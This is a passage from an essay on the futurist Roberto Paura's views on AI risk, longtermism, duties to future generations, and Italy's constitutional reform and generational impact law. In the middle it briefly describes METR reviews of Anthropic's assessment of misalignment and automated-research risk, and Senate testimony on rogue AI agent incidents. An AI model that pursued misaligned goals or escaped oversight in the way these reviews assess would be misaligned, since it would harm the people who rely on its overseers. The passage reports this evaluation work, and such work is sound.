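In the second study, however, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the result narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right, although the second study is a reason not to rule the effect out. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't treat the two kinds of risk as an either-or choice, which is close to what Paura had written two years earlier.

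The experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines, not how governments and foundations behave after years of lobbying. A participant can give both dangers a high score, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

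*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the claims a critic would have to establish to show distraction at that level. A critic who claims that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment in AI, for example, has to show that hype and investment grew, that talk of extinction caused the growth, and that the growth drew effort away from present harms. The second step is weak, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. The European AI law is also hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off. The version that legislators adopted in 2024 restricts biometric surveillance and regulates AI in hiring and credit, but also places duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. However, this is a single law, and it doesn't show that money went where it was most needed.

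Another difficulty with Paura's condition is that it assumes present and future problems are separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For instance, if AI-generated disinformation weakens a government's response to a pandemic, reducing disinformation addresses both a present problem and a future one. The more such cases there are, the less often anyone has to choose between the two.

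### Imitation and replacement

In June 2025 Paura returned to AI in an essay on why technologies out of *Star Trek* hadn't produced the world of *Star Trek*, and he was much less impressed. He writes that people got carried away after ChatGPT and GPT-4. In his view, the systems only simulated intelligence, and they gave wrong answers with the confidence of a student who hasn't studied for the exam. He quotes the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, who says that AI is "not at all intelligent" and that machine learning reproduces the statistical frequencies of past data and never invents anything. Paura agrees, and concludes that generative AI can't make real predictions because it can't recognise or produce anything new. He finds its prose and pictures banal and easy to spot.

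The danger Paura describes, which has little to do with Bostrom's, is that AI companies take writers' and artists' work without paying for it and then sell machines that do the same work. He thinks this and other innovations come from a single drive to replace human beings, which he calls the only real, though unconscious, aim of the modern economy.

That continues two older themes, since he worried about automation in 2017 and blamed capitalism in 2019. But his descriptions of AI in 2017 and 2025 differ. In 2017 he saw the danger in minds so unlike ours that we might not recognise them, whereas in 2025 he describes generative AI as a "statistical variant" of ourselves that reasons as we do, only faster, and makes the same mistakes. He also attributed the habit of seeing human intentions in software to magical thinking in 2017, yet in 2025 he writes, perhaps only for effect, that the AIs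 were making fun of us and wanted to deceive us.

The two essays are compatible if the first is about future machines and the second about today's. Someone could believe that chatbots are a dead end and that another kind of AI will one day be dangerous, but Paura doesn't say this. The 2025 essay mentions neither alignment nor extinction, so we can't tell from it whether he still finds the paperclip scenario plausible.

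### How his judgements of AI have held up

The claim that AI can't produce anything new was doubtful even when Paura made it. In May 2025, three weeks before his essay, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests pick out the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids, of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The saving is tiny, but a system that only repeated the most frequent patterns in past data would have repeated Strassen's method.

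Another success came in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The problems were new, and the models had to write out full proofs.

AI proofs don't refute everything in Paura's 2025 essay. A model can be good at mathematics and still write dull prose, and a proof is no evidence that AI can detect the faint early signs of a social crisis, as Paura wanted it to do in his work as a futurist. The proofs strengthen his worry about replacement, since a machine that can do the work threatens the people who do it now more than one that only appears to.

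His April 2023 judgement that superintelligence wasn't imminent has held up better, since no system in late 2026 far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. But "perhaps never" is harder to defend than it was, and the present risk assessments depend heavily on what AI still can't do.

The most relevant of these is a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They call the review relatively lightweight. It rests only on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that the company has since described for independent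 evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

AI's limited ability may not remain reassuring for long. In his 2025 essay, Paura recalls the mathematician Irving John Good's prediction that AI would be humanity's last invention, because intelligent machines would make all the later ones, and contrasts it with the banality of generative AI. For safety, the most important part of the prediction is whether AI can speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

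Neither review supports a figure like Ord's 1 in 10, which covers a whole century. But both reviews, along with recent political discussion, make it harder to treat AI risk as a problem for the distant future, as Paura did in 2023. In September 2026 METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) dealt with incidents that had already happened, including one that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. If loss of control is partly a present problem, Paura's condition is no longer a reason to put it second.

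Paura ended the June 2025 essay by saying he would have to come back to the drive to replace human beings, but he doesn't seem to have published another essay on AI since. Osservatorio AI4Innovation's *AI e declino demografico* (2026), the programme of a webinar held on 24 March, lists him on a panel about generative AI, productivity and scenarios for 2030. The webinar was about how to keep innovation going as the population declines, which brings together two of his long-standing concerns, but the programme gives only the speakers and their topics.

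## What does Paura think we owe to future generations?

Paura thinks people alive today are right to care about future generations, and he wants the future to stay open instead of repeating the present. He doesn't develop this into a theory. His view comes from remarks in book reviews, an essay on death and an editorial for his journal, and he doesn't say in any of them how much people today ought to give up.

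### Long-term thinking without Musk

In the April 2023 essay, Paura denies that worrying about future generations is a mistake in itself. This is a cautious claim, because it defends people who already care about the future without implying that others should too.

Paura supports this view with two examples that have nothing to do with Musk. One is Italy's 2022 constitutional reform, which mentions the interest of future generations. The other is *Now for the Long Term*, a 2013 report by the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the commission, and its members included the economist Amartya Sen and Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile. They wanted international institutions to pay more attention to long-term challenges and to the wellbeing of later generations. Paura asks whether anyone should accuse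 them of longtermist extremism.

The commission is a good example of long-term thinking that doesn't involve Musk, but it has links to the longtermists. Paura points out that the Oxford Martin School was also where Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute began, and that Ord worked at the school. He adds that Martin Rees, who founded Cambridge's centre for the study of existential risk, has worked to set up a parliamentary commission on future generations in Britain.

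### Presentism and falling birth rates

Paura uses the term "presentism" for a society's neglect of the future and describes it as the opposite problem to longtermism. He writes that people saw presentism as the great evil of the modern age until recently, but that some critics of longtermism now treat it almost as a virtue, because they think eccentric billionaires complain about presentism to distract everyone from today's problems.

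His main example is falling birth rates. He expects the population to shrink sooner than most people expect, and he thinks societies are unprepared for it. He also thinks the public is too quick to welcome the decline as good for the planet. People tend to have fewer children as they get richer, but they also tend to consume more, so a smaller, richer population could do more environmental damage than a larger, poorer one.

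As Paura fears, total consumption could rise even if the population fell by a quarter, as long as each person consumed over a third more. But this is only an argument against complacency. It isn't a reason to have more children, because at any given income per person, fewer people consume less in total. The link between wealth and environmental damage can also weaken. Several rich countries have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew.

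Paura's point about preparation is stronger. In *Giustizia e generazioni future*, the political philosophers Biale and Floris (2025) cite a World Health Organization forecast that the number of older people will double to 2.1 billion by 2050, which will strain welfare states. They also describe an effect Paura doesn't discuss, that as young people become a smaller share of the electorate, politicians have less reason to listen to those who will live longest with their decisions.

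Paura is concerned about people who will live in societies that haven't prepared for them. For a longtermist like Bostrom, he writes, the question is instead how many billions of billions of people might not live a billion years from now if we don't have children today.

The contrast is real, but the article Paura cites, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), is about delays in settling space, not birth rates. Bostrom estimated how many possible lives humanity loses through such delays. He concluded that utilitarians should still put safety before speed, since cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

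### The extended present

Two years before the Musk essay, Paura's *Finitudine ed escatologia nell'era del presente esteso* ("Finitude and eschatology in the age of the extended present") connected the loss of the future with how people think about death. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with death, judgement and the end of the world. The essay, dated 26 February 2021, reviews two books on the afterlife and a philosophical novel.

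Paura takes the term "extended present" from the sociologist Helga Nowotny. In it, time still moves forward, but the future only repeats what happens now, in cycles of days, years, births and deaths. People have "colonised" the future with buildings, technologies, laws, banks and insurance, which reduce risk and keep things as they are. Nowotny and the sociologist Barbara Adam think older societies had many ways of looking beyond the cycles of everyday life and that ours has lost them all.

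Paura wonders whether Christianity went through a similar change much earlier. Many historians believe that Jesus and his first followers expected God's kingdom to arrive soon. When it didn't, Christians gradually turned from this shared hope to a private one about what happens to each soul after death.

Paura doesn't think science offers a good substitute. He largely follows the philosopher Telmo Pievani, who considers several candidates in his novel. Settling space only postpones the end, because the universe will die too. People who want to freeze bodies until someone finds a cure for death overlook how deeply evolution has built mortality into us. Progress can go backwards, and its solutions create new problems. Paura concludes that people can hope to work in the world "generation after generation" to bring it closer to what they want, knowing that the effort may never end.

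Paura presents this work as a hope rather than a duty. Kant asked separately what we ought to do and what we may hope, and Paura is answering the second question. He doesn't say that a generation that refused to do the work would wrong the next one.

Like Paura, longtermists are also willing to act without any assurance of success, which is why they use expected value. But Paura considers the work worth doing without estimating how likely it is to succeed.

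### Using the future and imposing it

In an editorial for *Futuri*, written before the 2025 Naples conference, Paura applied the idea of the extended present to his own profession. He warned futurists against "using" the future, by which he means treating it as another resource for present needs.

Paura thinks the habit of short-term forecasting grew from the 1980s, when futurists began to borrow the methods of corporate management. In 1972 the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* had made projections to 2100. Forecasts now rarely go beyond ten years, which Paura says is usually as far ahead as a company that answers to its shareholders can look. Forecasters aim to avoid big surprises, so they extend the present instead of exploring what else could happen. Paura wants futurists to "dare" the future by questioning the present order and proposing alternatives.

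In his 2019 essay, Paura objected to a few people choosing the future for everyone. He wrote that society can imagine only one future, of perpetual growth and ever more powerful computers, and that the richest 1 per cent, whom he describes as white, male and Western, impose it on the rest. As an alternative, he discussed four scenarios by the writer Peter Frase, which differ in whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical.

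| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism: machines do the work and everyone benefits | Rentism: owners of intellectual property live off everyone else's use of it |
| Scarcity | Socialism: communities share and recycle what is left | Exterminism: the rich retreat to safe places and let the others die |

Frase treats these as deliberate exaggerations. Humanity survives in all four, even exterminism, so someone who cared only about the survival of the species would have little reason to prefer one to another. Paura clearly cares which one we get, and so do many longtermists, as Ord's definition of existential catastrophe shows.

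### Open futures and expected value

Together, these texts suggest that Paura cares most about keeping several futures possible and letting many people help choose between them. This is an interpretation, because he doesn't compare his view with strong longtermism in these terms. Strong longtermists compare options by expected value, so who decides matters to them mainly because it affects the result.

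The two approaches could lead to different conclusions. Suppose a small group of engineers could set up a system that made extinction less likely but that nobody could ever change. A strong longtermist would weigh the lives it might save against the danger of making a mistake permanent. Paura would probably object before weighing either, because the rest of humanity had no say.

Longtermists can reply that they want an open future too. MacAskill warns against locking in today's values and argues for a world that keeps exploring different moral views. Ord wants humanity to reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible. A moderate longtermist can welcome the Oxford Martin Commission, constitutional reform and better preparation for an ageing population, and also object to Musk.

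The reply is largely right, and most of what Paura says about future generations is compatible with MacAskill's book. But that doesn't make Paura a longtermist, because Paura accepts that caring about future generations is no mistake without claiming that it is a key priority.

### What Paura's view leaves out

Paura gives no rule for weighing present claims against future ones. A government that wanted to keep the future open still wouldn't know, for example, whether to spend a billion euros on today's pensions or on flood defences that will mostly protect people born after 2080. Paura praises a forecast that ran to 2100 and keeps his distance from calculations about the next billion years, but he doesn't say how far ahead our obligations reach.

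He also doesn't discuss the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. Biale and Floris explain it with a choice between two policies. Under policy X, people today spend heavily on limiting climate change. Under policy Y, they spend the same resources on tiny benefits for themselves, and people living two thousand years from now suffer terribly from the climate.

Policy Y seems plainly unjust, yet it can be hard to say whom it has wronged. Such a large decision changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two thousand years the population is entirely different from the one policy X would have produced. The people who suffer under Y would never have existed under X. If their lives are still worth living, Y hasn't made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

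One response is to judge a policy by the total wellbeing it produces, whoever enjoys it. X is better by this standard if the two populations are about the same size. But the standard also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish.

It would also bring Paura back to Bostrom's missing people. If total wellbeing is what matters, the lives that never begin are a loss that Paura, like the longtermists, has to count. If an act is bad only when it is bad for someone, he will struggle to say what is wrong with Y. He could avoid both problems by saying that whoever lives in the future is entitled to certain conditions, including some freedom to choose how to live, whether or not they would have existed otherwise. This would fit his other views, but he doesn't propose it.

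His objection to the power of a rich minority faces a different difficulty. Some philosophers think justice is mainly about people relating to each other as equals, and that one person dominates another by having arbitrary power to interfere in their choices. Biale and Floris point out that this view is hard to apply between distant generations. Today's billionaires will be dead by 2500, so they won't be able to interfere in the choices of people living then.

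Some philosophers answer that lasting institutions connect the generations. The extended present fits this answer well, since laws, banks and buildings keep limiting choices long after their makers have died. The difficulty also disappears for people alive now who have lost their say, and Paura mostly writes about them.

In *Dare voce alle generazioni future*, the philosopher of law Menga (2022) also criticizes a "presentist" bias, but he finds it in moral and legal theory. In contract theories, people agree on rules for their mutual advantage, and future people can't negotiate or do anything for us in return. Utilitarians have to add up benefits and harms in a distant future they know too little about. Menga proposes a new account of political representation that includes claims from the future. He asks how institutions can represent people who don't exist yet, whereas Paura is more concerned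 that living people can no longer imagine a different future.

### Future generations in Italian law

The reform Paura cites partly answers the question of weighing. *La valutazione di impatto generazionale* (Mazzantini and Sarpi, 2026), a Senate paper, reproduces the new text of Article 9 of the constitution. The Republic now protects the environment, biodiversity and ecosystems, "also in the interest of future generations". Parliament also changed Article 41 so that private business may not harm the environment. Paura describes the reform as protecting the interest of future generations, which is broader than the text. Article 9 gives their interest as a reason for protecting the environment and doesn't mention debt, pandemics or technology.

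In *Protection of Fundamental Rights of Future Generations*, the Constitutional Court judge Sciarrone Alibrandi (2026) says most lawyers think future generations have protected interests but not rights, because nobody yet exists to hold the rights. She also says the reform largely confirmed what the court had already decided. The court first referred to future generations in 1988, in an environmental case.

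Her account of ruling 105 of 2024 shows how the court weighs future generations' interests. The courts had seized a polluting industrial plant, but Parliament let it keep operating because the state considered it strategically important. The judges wrote that present generations have a duty to preserve the environment for later ones. But they also kept to their principle that no constitutional value is a "tyrant" over the others, so the environment has to be balanced against jobs and production, and compromises are acceptable at least for a time. This is more guidance than Paura gives, though it isn't a formula. Strong longtermists would probably object that the balance gives too little weight to the enormous number of future people.

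The judges come closest to Paura in their rulings on public money, where they share his concern that future people should still have choices to make. In 2018 they warned that legislators who ignore the medium and long term may irreversibly limit what later governments can decide, because the money will already have been spent.

Parliament has since gone further with Law 167 of 2025, which requires the government to assess in advance how its legislation will affect young people and future generations. The law has been in force since 29 November 2025, according to the Dipartimento per le politiche giovanili's *Dibattiti e riforme attuali*. Mazzantini and Sarpi explain that the assessment covers social and environmental effects and is meant to inform decisions. It doesn't apply to decree-laws, emergency measures that take effect immediately and that Italian governments often use.

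Paura's Italian Institute for the Future has described itself as an institutional member of ASviS, an alliance of Italian organisations that promotes sustainable development. ASviS's *La valutazione d'impatto generazionale delle leggi* welcomes the principle behind the law as extremely important. But the institute's membership is not evidence that Paura himself helped bring about the law.

The government is still putting the assessment into practice. *Leggi sotto esame generazionale* (NT+ Diritto, 4 December 2026) reports that a decree of 14 October adds the assessment to the existing analysis of new rules. The decree takes effect only when the government publishes a new guide to that analysis.

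In an earlier decree, issued in June, the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, 2026) set out how a national observatory will monitor the assessments. Its twelve members all represent ministries or government departments. They can consult universities and public research bodies, but they have no extra money and their recommendations aren't binding.

Bisol and Capoani (2026), in *Una misura del conto lasciato ai giovani*, argue that the assessment will become a formality unless it shows the costs, benefits and risks that policies pass on to later years. For now, whether it does depends largely on the departments that write the rules.
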